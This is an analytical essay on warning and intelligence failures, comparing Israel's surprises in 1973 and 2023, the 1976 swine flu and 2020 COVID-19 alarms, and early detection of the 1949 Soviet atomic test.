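By early October 1973, the Egyptian and Syrian deployments were larger than any before. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part* counts 23 unequivocal warnings from the best sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, between mid-July and the start of the war. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, gave his superior written evidence of Egyptian war preparations on 1 October and again on 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.

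The directorate explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. Almost any new report could fit this explanation, because a realistic exercise looks like preparation for an attack. Egypt also tried to reinforce it. On 4 October its media reported that 20,000 reservists had gone home, and just before the assault special squads wandered along the canal without helmets (Jewish Virtual Library).

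Zeira did have a way to test the Concept. Israel had planted listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection", which could pick up conversations among the most senior officials. In May they had helped show that the exercise was only an exercise. Zeira later told the Agranat Commission that these devices were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. The arrangement was sound in principle, because he had named in advance the observation that would make him give up his theory.

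But the devices were off. Egypt had discovered one, and from June the Israelis ran the rest only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they worked. Only Zeira could order further use, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. His officers repeatedly asked him to do so in the days before the war. Stein writes that he allowed one test on 4 October and then had the devices switched off again. When Dayan asked what the lines from Egypt were carrying, Zeira answered that they were "absolutely quiet". The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports that Dayan and Elazar believed the devices were running and had picked up nothing. The prime minister, Golda Meir, testified that her knowledge of them had reassured her. Bar-Joseph, in *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), calls this misunderstanding the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its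 failure to mobilise. Israel's leaders counted the silence as strong evidence of peace, although a device that is off is equally silent before a war and before an exercise.

On the eve of the war, the directorate's research department circulated a paper that listed many Egyptian and Syrian war preparations, but paragraph 40 rated the probability that Egypt intended to fight as low. Five of the department's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria considered war certain or highly likely, but the paper's readers did not know this. In a briefing that Ynet quotes, Zeira called the likelihood "low and even lower than low", although he admitted to more question marks than the day before. Elazar accepted the estimate. Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, stresses that Elazar still put the regular army on high alert that day. However, Elazar did not call up the reserves, on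 which Israel's defence depended. At about 4.30 the next morning, after a further warning from the spy in Sadat's circle, Zeira announced that war would begin at 18.00. It began at 14.00, so the army had nine and a half hours' warning.

### What the Agranat Commission changed

The commission blamed the directorate's "obdurate adherence" to the Concept. It also criticised Zeira for promising the army, without grounds, that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up of reserves. The army had based its defence plans on this promise and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research, and cleared Dayan and Meir of direct responsibility.

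Some writers find this too harsh. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the Concept as the kind of flexible working assumption that every analyst needs. The head of research, Arye Shalev, similarly testified to the commission that he had been willing to reassess the Concept from time to time. The commission compared his testimony with his department's documents and found that the department's evaluations had never departed from the Concept. The assumption was not flexible in practice, because the department kept it even in the face of an unprecedented deployment.

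After the 1973 war, Israel made two reforms to how it assessed intelligence. Before the war, only one body had assessed it, and the government saw only that body's conclusions. Israel gave the Mossad and the domestic security service, the Shin Bet, their own analysts, who could take their estimates straight to political leaders. Inside military intelligence, Zeira's successor set up a review department to argue the opposite case. Israelis call it the Devil's Advocate, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase for "the opposite is more likely". Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the director of military intelligence.

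The directorate soon missed another change in Sadat's strategy, this time towards peace. When he flew to Israel in 1977 to open negotiations, it still thought the visit might be part of a deception.

### Jericho Wall

By 2023 the directorate had a new concept, that Israel had deterred Hamas. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, traced this belief to the short war of May 2021. According to a summary by FDD (2025), an American think tank, officers thought that the war had taught Hamas a lesson and that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was a pragmatist who did not want a major escalation. Israeli confidence grew each time Hamas stayed out of fighting between Israel and a smaller Gaza group, in August 2022 and May 2023.

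The evidence for this was weaker than the evidence for the Concept had been. In 1973, as Stein observes, the directorate at least had Egyptian officers explaining what they were waiting for, but in 2023 it inferred Hamas's intentions from what Hamas had not done. An organisation that is saving its forces for a large surprise attack also stays out of small wars, and the inquiry found that Hamas was saving its forces for such an attack. Hamas had discussed a large attack since the 2014 Gaza war and considered launching one in May 2021, the German broadcaster DW reports. The inquiry also found that Hamas decided on the attack in April 2022 and chose the date, 7 October, in May 2023, according to Israel365 News.

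Unit 8200, the directorate's communications interception unit, obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022, and the Israelis named it "Jericho Wall". It described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic machine guns on the border fence, and gunmen on motorcycles and paragliders who would seize outposts and villages and take hostages. Several senior officers, including the head of military intelligence, received a briefing on the plan and decided that Hamas could not carry out anything so ambitious. Herzi Halevi, chief of staff at the time of the attack, first heard of the plan two weeks into the war (Ynet).

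In July 2023 a junior non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom the press calls "V", warned that Hamas intended a massacre in the border communities. According to Lawfare, this was one of three written warnings in six months. V had found that Hamas's exercises matched the plan. The American research institute IDA reprints a last e-mail that V wrote shortly before the attack: "It is no longer a plan only on paper". The Jerusalem Post reports that a lieutenant colonel in the Gaza Division thought a major invasion was fantasy and either held V's warnings back or passed them on late and vaguely. Soldiers who watched the border on camera reported that Hamas had built a copy of an Israeli observation post and was practising drone attacks on it, but their commanders took no notice. On 19 September the division circulated a document on Hamas's plans to take up to 250 hostages, but the worst case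 under consideration was a few dozen attackers at three points (Nordot, relaying the Israeli broadcaster Kan).

An alert in autumn 2023 resembled the one in May 1973. In late September some officers in Southern Command thought a limited raid so likely that they proposed a pre-emptive strike. The army rejected the strike but sent extra infantry, alerted the air force and called up reserve intelligence officers. When nothing happened, commanders concluded that deterrence was working, and later moved forces away from the border.

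### The night of 6 October 2023

The signs that reached Israel that night were few and ambiguous. Around 23.00 a young intelligence officer received indications that a known Hamas commander was preparing for a raid. Hamas fighters were also activating Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Early press reports put the number in the hundreds, but the Shin Bet's inquiry counted 45 over about a day and a half, according to Michigan Public's (2025) summary. Officers discounted the activations because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time of year in 2022.

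That comparison may have misled the Israelis. According to Ynet, Hamas had planned to invade during the Jewish holidays in autumn 2022 but postponed the attack. If the 2022 cards were part of the preparations for it, the Israelis had mistaken them for normal autumn activity.

Senior officers conferred by telephone at about midnight and again at about three. They put the chance of an attack before morning at "almost zero" (Israel Hayom, 2026) and took the activity for an exercise or for Hamas's reaction to something it expected Israel to do. But at 3.03 the Shin Bet alerted other agencies that the phones and other signs could point to an offensive, and a small team went south. Nobody woke the political leaders. The attack began at 6.29, and some 5,500 attackers crossed the border through 114 breaches in the fence, according to the army figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct.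 7 failures*.

In 2023, as when Dayan asked about the Egyptian lines in 1973, the people judging the evidence did not know that part of the listening system was off. A technical system in Unit 8200 failed at about 23.00 and did not work again until 5.00. The unit's commander claims to have reported the failure, but the report never reached the senior officers.

### Why the reforms did not help

Both reforms still existed in 2023, in reduced form. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, Israel had cut the Devil's Advocate department's staff and lowered its commander's rank, and the department had lost its relevance. Even so, its head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, and wrote twice to all senior decision-makers, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit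 tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

The weakness is partly in the design. When an office exists to disagree, readers learn little from its disagreement because they expect it whatever the evidence. Its dissent is informative only if the office sometimes endorses the main estimate or names evidence that the estimate cannot explain. Readers also have to answer the dissent. In September 2023, it would have taken very little effort to require the head of research to reply in writing and state which observations would change the estimate.

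Having several agencies helped even less. The Shin Bet and military intelligence both watched Gaza, had people on the calls that night, and believed in deterrence. Two agencies that share an assumption and much of their data provide little more of a check than one. In the spring of 2023, military intelligence also stopped most of its collection on the intentions of Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders and moved the effort to rockets. That left three junior people in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. By the autumn, military intelligence was therefore missing some warning signs entirely, in addition to those that officers misread or did not pass on.

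Stein adds a political explanation. In March and July 2023 the head of research in military intelligence warned the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that the conflict over his judicial reforms was tempting Israel's enemies to attack, and the head of the Shin Bet told him that war was coming. Netanyahu dismissed this as exaggerated and made it known that he wanted detailed information with any future warning. The belief that Hamas was quiet also suited a coalition whose priority was the West Bank, so its ministers had no reason to question it. Stein acknowledges that the evidence is not definitive without an official commission. The argument seems plausible for the months before the attack, but it can't explain the last night, when the politicians were asleep. Meir and Dayan questioned their intelligence chiefs repeatedly but did no better on the decisive point, because they trusted the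 devices.

### Would an indicator list have worked?

American intelligence agencies began to use indicator lists in about 1948, and Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst in Washington, wrote the classic account of the method. An *indicator* is a step that an adversary would probably take before attacking, and an *indication* is evidence that the adversary is taking it. Analysts draw up the list in quiet times from what any army must do before a war, what they know of the adversary's doctrine, and what the adversary did in its last crisis. They break broad steps such as "mobilisation" into a dozen or more specific ones that a collector could observe. They then enter each indication in a chronology by the date of the event, since reports of steps that began in the same week may reach headquarters months apart.

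Grabo did not expect much from checking off a list of indicators, because even before a major war an adversary takes only some of the listed steps, and the defender sees only some of those. The last days before the war may bring fewer new indications than the preceding weeks, which analysts can mistake for a falling threat. Grabo thought the strongest evidence of intent was usually an extraordinary military build-up, because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use the forces.

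By that standard the method gives the right answer in 1973. But the paper with paragraph 40 already listed positive indications, and the department used the Concept to overrule them. The list did not weight the indications. Suppose, with invented figures, that troops move up to the canal before 95% of attacks and in 90% of large exercises. Seeing them move multiplies the odds of war by only 95/90, or 1.06. Suppose also that the families of foreign advisers fly home before 30% of attacks but during only 1% of exercises. Seeing them leave multiplies the odds by 30. If the odds start at 1 to 99, ten independent indications of the weaker kind leave the probability of war below 2%, while one of the stronger kind raises it to 23%. On the night of 4 October 1973, Israel learned that the Soviet advisers' families were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that this had troubled him because he could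 not explain it, but he kept the Concept.

A standard indicator list would have done worse in 2023. Hamas had no national reserves to mobilise, and it rehearsed openly at the fence for months so that Israeli observers would get used to it. But Hamas's own attack plan, Jericho Wall, served as an indicator list. V checked each exercise against it and was right about the attack, though not its date, but this method had no official standing in the Gaza Division.

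### Can such failures be eliminated?

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that reforms cannot prevent intelligence failures. Evidence of an attack is ambiguous until late, leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and reforms weaken as memory of the last disaster fades. He retells the story of a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. Judged by the number of correct forecasts, this official would beat almost any rival. Betts also thought that most remedies create new problems. Assuming the worst produces alarms like that of May 1973, and giving every view a strong advocate strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones. His later book, as summarised in CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, adds that policymakers cannot demand both competing opinions and a single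 agreed line. The Devil's Advocate department declined as he predicted such reforms would.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, says this argument left the field with a paradox: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures will keep happening. One reply is that particular failures have specific, avoidable causes. Bar-Joseph's work on the listening devices supports this, since Zeira needed only to tell Dayan that they were off. Betts could answer that the next failure will have a different cause, but one of the causes in 2023 was nearly the same. A rule that every report of silence must state whether the sensor was working would have applied on both nights.

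Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. The objection fits both cases well, since Israel had partial warnings and took partial measures each time. Shapira, in *Early Warning Revisited*, a study for the Israeli army, proposes that warning should also cover changes that undermine Israel's own assumptions, and that commanders should share the work. That would direct attention to Sadat's 1972 decision instead of the date of his attack. The proposal still depends on officers being willing to report that their own premise has failed.

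Even if Betts is right, a defender can rely less on warning. Let $C$ be the cost of a precaution, $L$ the loss it would prevent if an attack came, and $p$ the probability of an attack. The precaution is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a partial call-up of reserves costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, a probability of attack above 1% justifies it. "Low probability" could mean 0.5% or 10%, so a commander cannot tell from the phrase whether to act. Elazar's alert of 5 October 1973 partly followed this logic. In the years before 2023, the army instead reduced its troops along the Gaza border because it trusted the fence to give warning and hold attackers back. In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen Hamas fighters had got through an earlier version of the fence, and the army apparently never tested the new one.

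## Two pandemic alarms: swine flu in 1976 and COVID-19 in 2020

Precautions against unlikely disasters usually turn out to have been unnecessary. In 1976 American health officials set out to vaccinate the entire population against a new influenza virus, but the virus never spread. In early 2020 governments received an official alarm about COVID-19 while they still had time to act, but most spent the next month waiting. The start of a pandemic is a regime change because a virus to which people have no immunity begins to pass steadily from person to person. In its first weeks, a pandemic looks much like a local outbreak that will die out.

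### Fort Dix, January to March 1976

By mid-January 1976, many of the recruits who had arrived after Christmas at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, had fevers and coughs. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study written for the US health secretary, describes how the state's chief epidemiologist bet the senior army doctor that they had influenza. The doctor sent throat cultures to the state laboratory to settle the bet. The epidemiologist won, as most of the viruses were that winter's ordinary strain, A/Victoria, but the laboratory could not identify the rest. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal disease agency, identified four of them as swine flu. One came from a recruit who had refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died.

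Specialists believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Many experts also thought a pandemic was nearly due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, had just written in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years. He based this rule on two intervals, 1946 to 1957 and 1957 to 1968.

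Army doctors quickly made a thorough search for more cases. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that they tested stored blood from earlier patients and found eight more cases, bringing the total to 13. They later estimated that the virus had infected about 230 recruits. None of the patients they interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus had clearly passed between people. But the last known patient entered hospital on 9 February. Health officials documented 301 influenza infections in New Jersey and Delaware that winter, all with the A/Victoria strain, and nobody found the new virus outside the base.

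Walter Dowdle ran the CDC laboratory that identified the virus. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), he writes that a month after the outbreak there was no evidence for or against a coming pandemic, because nobody had seen a situation like it. This may slightly understate the evidence against a pandemic, since a month of intensive searching had found no further cases. That was not strong evidence, however, because influenza often fades in spring and returns in autumn.

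### How a possibility became a programme

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg found in interviews that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent but did not tell each other these figures. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote in a memorandum to his superiors of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, although nobody had found a new case since the advisers met, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

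Sencer's memorandum called the situation "go or no go". Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, production could not restart for months. This set a real deadline for making vaccine, but Sencer also tied the decision to vaccinate everyone to it, though that decision could have waited until the summer.

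One adviser, Russell Alexander, had tried to separate making the vaccine from giving it. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies, and he asked the meeting at what point in the disease's spread and in the preparations they would stop and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection, and they feared that air travel would carry the virus across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. A colleague also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

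President Gerald Ford met a group of prominent scientists on 24 March. He asked for a show of hands, then asked for objections and heard none. Alexander was not on the guest list. That afternoon Ford announced on television that he was asking Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. The deaths were a coincidence, and such coincidences were to be expected. The CDC estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, vaccinated or not, but it published this figure only after the scare had started. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. That autumn doctors found only one case of swine flu in the country that they could not trace directly to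 pigs.

The side effect that ended the programme, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was real. This rare nerve disorder paralyses patients, usually temporarily, and kills some of them. In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a case after vaccination, and within about a week Minnesota had three more and Alabama had three. The CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found a higher rate among vaccinated people. Ford agreed to halt the programme on 16 December. The CDC soon estimated the risk at one case per 105,000 vaccinations, about eleven times the normal rate. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of 7.6 times the normal rate, or about ten extra cases per million. A 2024 review, *Guillain-Barré syndrome*, gives 4.9 to 5.9 per million. Over 40 million vaccinations, these figures imply roughly 200 to 400 cases. The vaccine's benefits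 would have outweighed this harm in a pandemic, but no pandemic occurred.

### No agreed point at which to reconsider

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in 1977 that a programme based on so little data should have had fixed points for formal re-evaluation. Sencer objected that officials had reviewed it three times, in June, July and December. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg go further than the auditors, arguing that a review achieves little unless the original decision listed its assumptions and the evidence that would overturn them. Ford had been told in March that a pandemic was possible but that its probability was "unknown". Both were still true in July, so he had no grounds for changing his mind. Neustadt and Fineberg propose that officials answer a version of Alexander's question in advance: "Which evidence would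 make us alter course to what?"

A rough calculation shows how much an answer could have been worth. Suppose the advisers had agreed in March on a 10% chance of a pandemic, and also that a pandemic virus would show itself somewhere in the world by October with 80% probability, since the southern hemisphere's winter falls in between. Silence until October would then have cut the probability to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2\%$$

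Officials might still have vaccinated at 2%, but they would have had to argue for it, and a stockpile would have looked much better than it did in March. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest using a second outbreak of a stated size as a simple trigger. Some of the sceptical state officials told them that, given such a signal, they could have planned and vaccinated within two months. That is easy to say in hindsight, and a fast pandemic could have done a lot of damage in two months.

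Sencer never accepted that the decision was wrong. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction" when lives are at stake. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down 1918, which is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memorandum, where the deaths of 1918–19 are the second fact listed. Their argument for overreaction justifies ordering the vaccine, since spending $135 million was a reasonable precaution against even a few percent chance of tens of thousands of deaths, but it does not justify starting mass injections in October, when there was no sign of the disease. Sencer lost his job in February 1977, and "swine flu" became shorthand for official panic.

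### From Wuhan to a declared pandemic

The doubts in 2020 were the opposite of those in 1976. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, later set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review how the pandemic was handled. Most of the dates below come from the panel's report, *COVID-19* (2021).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 to 2 January 2020 | Wuhan hospitals admit 41 patients who later test positive for the new virus |
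| 24 December | Doctors send a sample from a patient who is not responding to treatment to a private laboratory |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces 27 cases; WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists' genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
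| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts say on television that the virus is passing between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee divides; Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries |

Within about two weeks of the first of those admissions, several doctors had spotted the pattern, sent samples for sequencing and called the local disease control offices. China had built a system to send such observations straight to Beijing, but it produced no alert.

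### Why China's reporting system stayed silent

After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, which local officials had concealed, China spent about 700 million yuan on a direct reporting network. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* puts its coverage at 98% of medical agencies above county level. When a hospital entered a case, the national disease control centre, China CDC, would see it within hours. The network had a special category for unknown diseases, "pneumonia of unknown etiology". According to *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*, hospitals had to report any pneumonia patient who met five criteria: fever of at least 38 °C, chest images consistent with pneumonia, a normal or low white cell count, no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics, and no other diagnosis.

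Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, said in 2019 that he was very confident SARS would not recur. He learned of the Wuhan cases from group chats on the evening of 30 December, according to the political scientist Dali Yang in Good Authority's *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (2020). Gao telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease control office and found that the number of cases was already well above the reporting threshold.

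A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald in March 2020, attributes the delay in reporting cases to politics. Hospitals habitually asked local health officials before reporting anything embarrassing, and the officials preferred to handle problems within the province. On 3 January, a district official told a hospital doctor to report cases only after superiors had given notice. Some of the first cases entered the reporting system that day, when Beijing already knew about the outbreak.

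Politics explains the instruction of 3 January well, but the reporting system also had a weakness unrelated to politics. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* describes a three-month search in 2016 for patients at two Chinese hospitals who met the five criteria. Of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections, 335 qualified, and the doctors had reported none of them. The most common reason, given by 76% of the doctors, was that they didn't know the system existed. The criteria were also very broad. If doctors had followed them, the two hospitals would have reported over 100 cases a month, nearly all of them harmless to anyone else, and China CDC would have had to find the Wuhan cluster among reports from thousands of hospitals. The network had worked for bird flu and plague, according to a former deputy director of China CDC who spoke to the South China Morning Post, but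 doctors can test for those diseases specifically.

Another rule hid the spread of the virus. From 3 January Wuhan counted patients as part of the outbreak only if they had been to the Huanan seafood market or had close contact with a patient who had. Two later studies could link only 55 to 66% of early confirmed cases to the market. The rule therefore excluded many genuine cases, so the official figures seemed to confirm that the market was the source and that the outbreak had stopped growing. Wuhan reported no new infections for most of the first half of January.

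The delay led to many more infections. The Times cites one study in which acting a week earlier in January would have cut infections by two-thirds, and another in which acting three weeks earlier would have prevented 95% of them. Both figures imply that infections were doubling every four and a half to five days. They come from models that assume officials who knew earlier would have acted as forcefully as they eventually did.

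### Why WHO's committee divided

In January 2020, WHO's only formal alarm was the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs cross-border health alerts, the director-general can declare one only after consulting a committee of outside experts. The affected country may present its case to the committee.

The committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) listed 557 confirmed cases in China, a quarter of them reportedly severe, but the extent of spread between people was unclear. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency "given its restrictive and binary nature". They may have been prepared to support a lesser warning, but the regulations did not provide for one. The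 committee offered to meet again in about ten days. The all-or-nothing choice led it to take no action for a week, whereas Sencer got everything he asked for when he presented the same kind of choice in 1976.

By 30 January the count in China had risen to 7,711 confirmed cases, 12,167 suspected cases and 170 deaths (MLO's *WHO declares an international emergency* (2020)). Part of that rise came from wider testing, and the evidence from abroad was probably more important. Another 18 countries had 83 cases, seven of them in people who had not travelled to China, and the virus had spread between people in three of those countries (ABLE India's summary of the committee's statement, *WHO declares the new coronavirus outbreak a public health emergency*). This time the committee recommended a declaration, and the director-general made it the same day.

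The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak already met the criteria on 22 January, and that WHO should have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise, because new respiratory viruses very often spread this way. That assumption would have been right for COVID-19. The same assumption about swine flu in February 1976 would have been right at Fort Dix but wrong everywhere else.

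What governments did after the second meeting mattered more than the eight days between the two meetings. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". The committee had said on 30 January that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases, traced contacts and promoted distancing. Most did not start until March, when WHO used the word "pandemic", a term that did not appear in the regulations at the time. The Panel says governments delayed because they underestimated the threat and because, without certainty, "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting.

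The Panel found that the countries that did act early fared much better. Several of them, including South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam, had reorganised their health services after SARS. The Panel chose its 28 countries to cover the best, worst and middling death rates, so its comparison can't separate early action from other advantages, such as closed borders or experienced contact tracers. But the memory of SARS probably helped by giving officials a vivid idea of the new regime, which made them quicker to believe that it had arrived. Memories of 1918 had the same effect on Mathews in 1976, but misled him.

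### American testing rules and the Seattle Flu Study

Governments that waited in February could point to low case numbers, but these were low partly because of whom they tested. The Independent Panel notes that countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently come from Wuhan. The US rules were similar. In January the CDC advised doctors to test patients who had been in Wuhan or in close contact with a known or suspected case, and it later extended the travel criterion to the rest of mainland China. Until the last days of February, a patient in California with severe pneumonia but no such travel or contact did not qualify for a test.

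This was a sensible way to use scarce tests, because a traveller from Wuhan was far more likely to have the virus than anyone else with a cough. Tests were scarce because the kits that the CDC sent to state laboratories in early February had a faulty component, and federal rules slowed other laboratories in offering their own. But this approach could not show whether the virus was spreading inside the United States. If only travellers are tested, everyone who tests positive will be a traveller, even if thousands of other people are infected. Those untested infections would add nothing to the running total in Page's test.

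Reserving some tests for hospital patients with pneumonia and no link to China would have been a small change, and it would have helped. If officials had reserved 100 tests a day and 1% of those patients had the virus, the chance of at least one positive result would have been 63% on the first day and 95% within three days.

The Seattle Flu Study had nearly this design, by luck. Since 2018 its researchers had collected nasal swabs from people in the Seattle area with respiratory symptoms, whether or not they had travelled, to learn how influenza spreads through a city. In early 2020 the infectious disease specialist Helen Chu and her colleagues asked for permission to test the swabs for the new coronavirus. Federal officials refused because the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and the participants had agreed only to influenza research. Both rules protect patients in normal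 times. On 25 February the team began testing without permission, and within days it found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled abroad.

The teenager's virus was genetically close to that of the first known American patient, who had returned to the same county from Wuhan in January. Trevor Bedford, a geneticist on the team, inferred that the virus might have been spreading there unnoticed for about six weeks. Later analyses of more sequences pointed to a separate arrival in late January or early February, which shortens the period of undetected spread but still leaves several weeks. On 26 February, the CDC had confirmed a case in a Californian with no known exposure. Her test had been delayed because she did not meet the testing criteria. The CDC widened the criteria within two days, and in early March it let doctors decide whom to test.

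Perkins and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, later estimated how many infections the official figures had missed. They worked from imported cases, local deaths, and the limit on how much an epidemic can grow in a few weeks from a few imported infections. Their central estimate was about 109,000 infections by 12 March, of which only about 1,500, or roughly one in 70, had been confirmed. The 95% interval is very wide, from about 1,000 infections to 14 million. Their estimate of the trend is more useful. The share of symptomatic infections that testing detected fell during February, because infections grew faster than testing, and began to rise only in the last week of the month.

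The official count was therefore least complete when officials most needed it. A lagging indicator such as hospital deaths would eventually have risen, but the number of confirmed cases among travellers could have stayed low throughout a large domestic epidemic.

### The International Health Regulations as a reporting duty

The regulations also tell governments what to report and when, and some proposals for reporting duties on AI developers borrow from them. They bind 196 countries. The current version dates from 2005, after SARS, and has been in force since 2007. When local staff find more illness or death than expected, they must pass the information up. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, using a decision instrument with four questions:

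1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It must always notify WHO of SARS, smallpox, polio and new types of human influenza.

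The instrument requires very little certainty. On 31 December 2019 Wuhan described 27 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them critically ill. That was serious and unusual, so China had to notify WHO even if nobody could yet say whether the virus passed between people. The weakness is that the 24 hours start only with the national assessment, and a national authority cannot assess what a city has kept from it. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak from its willingness to tell other countries. Unwillingness can also arise within a state, as in Wuhan, where the local government was unwilling to tell the national government.

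Accounts differ on whether China met the duty. The Times reports that the government informed WHO's Beijing office on 31 December. According to the Panel's chronology, the office found Wuhan's public bulletin itself, other WHO staff saw a translated news report on ProMED, a disease mailing list, and Taiwan's health authorities e-mailed to ask for information. The 2005 regulations allow WHO to use unofficial sources like these and then demand verification from the country. WHO did so within three days, and might have had to wait longer without this provision.

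WHO could do little more than ask governments to cooperate. It could not enter a country without that country's permission, and its first mission reached Wuhan only on 20 January. It could not compel a government to hand over patient data or penalise one that reported late. Even after it declared an emergency, governments were free to ignore its recommendations, and in February most did. The Panel concluded that the regulations "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", partly because they require WHO to verify information and keep it confidential while an outbreak grows.

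WHO's member states adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The main addition is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one when an infectious disease that already counts as an international emergency is spreading widely in several countries, is overwhelming their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and needs a faster and better coordinated international response. A high risk of meeting the first three conditions is enough, so WHO can act before hospitals are full. The amendments also create a committee to oversee implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries pay for surveillance.

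The new level gives legal meaning to "pandemic", the word that finally moved governments to act in March 2020. It does not provide the step below a full emergency that some members of the emergency committee wanted that January. Negotiators discussed such an intermediate alert but left it out. WHO also gained no power to inspect or penalise countries, and the 24-hour deadline for notifying it still starts with the country's own assessment.

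Countries could opt out, and those that did remain under the older text. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, with its health secretary and secretary of state citing vague terms and a threat to national sovereignty. Italy and Israel announced rejections the same month. Austria also objected, mainly to give its parliament time to vote.

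## Two monitoring systems: the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the ozone hole

The International Health Regulations rely on governments to report their own outbreaks. No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to report its first atomic test in 1949, and it kept the test secret, but the United States found out within days because its air force was sampling the air for debris. The ozone hole over Antarctica took years to recognise, although British scientists on the ground and an American satellite were both measuring the ozone there. The ozone loss was harder to detect than an explosion because it happened over about a decade, but part of the difference in delay came from how people had organised the measurements.

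### The forecast of 1953

From 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that the office's projections became "more precise but less accurate" with analysis. In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). The office repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

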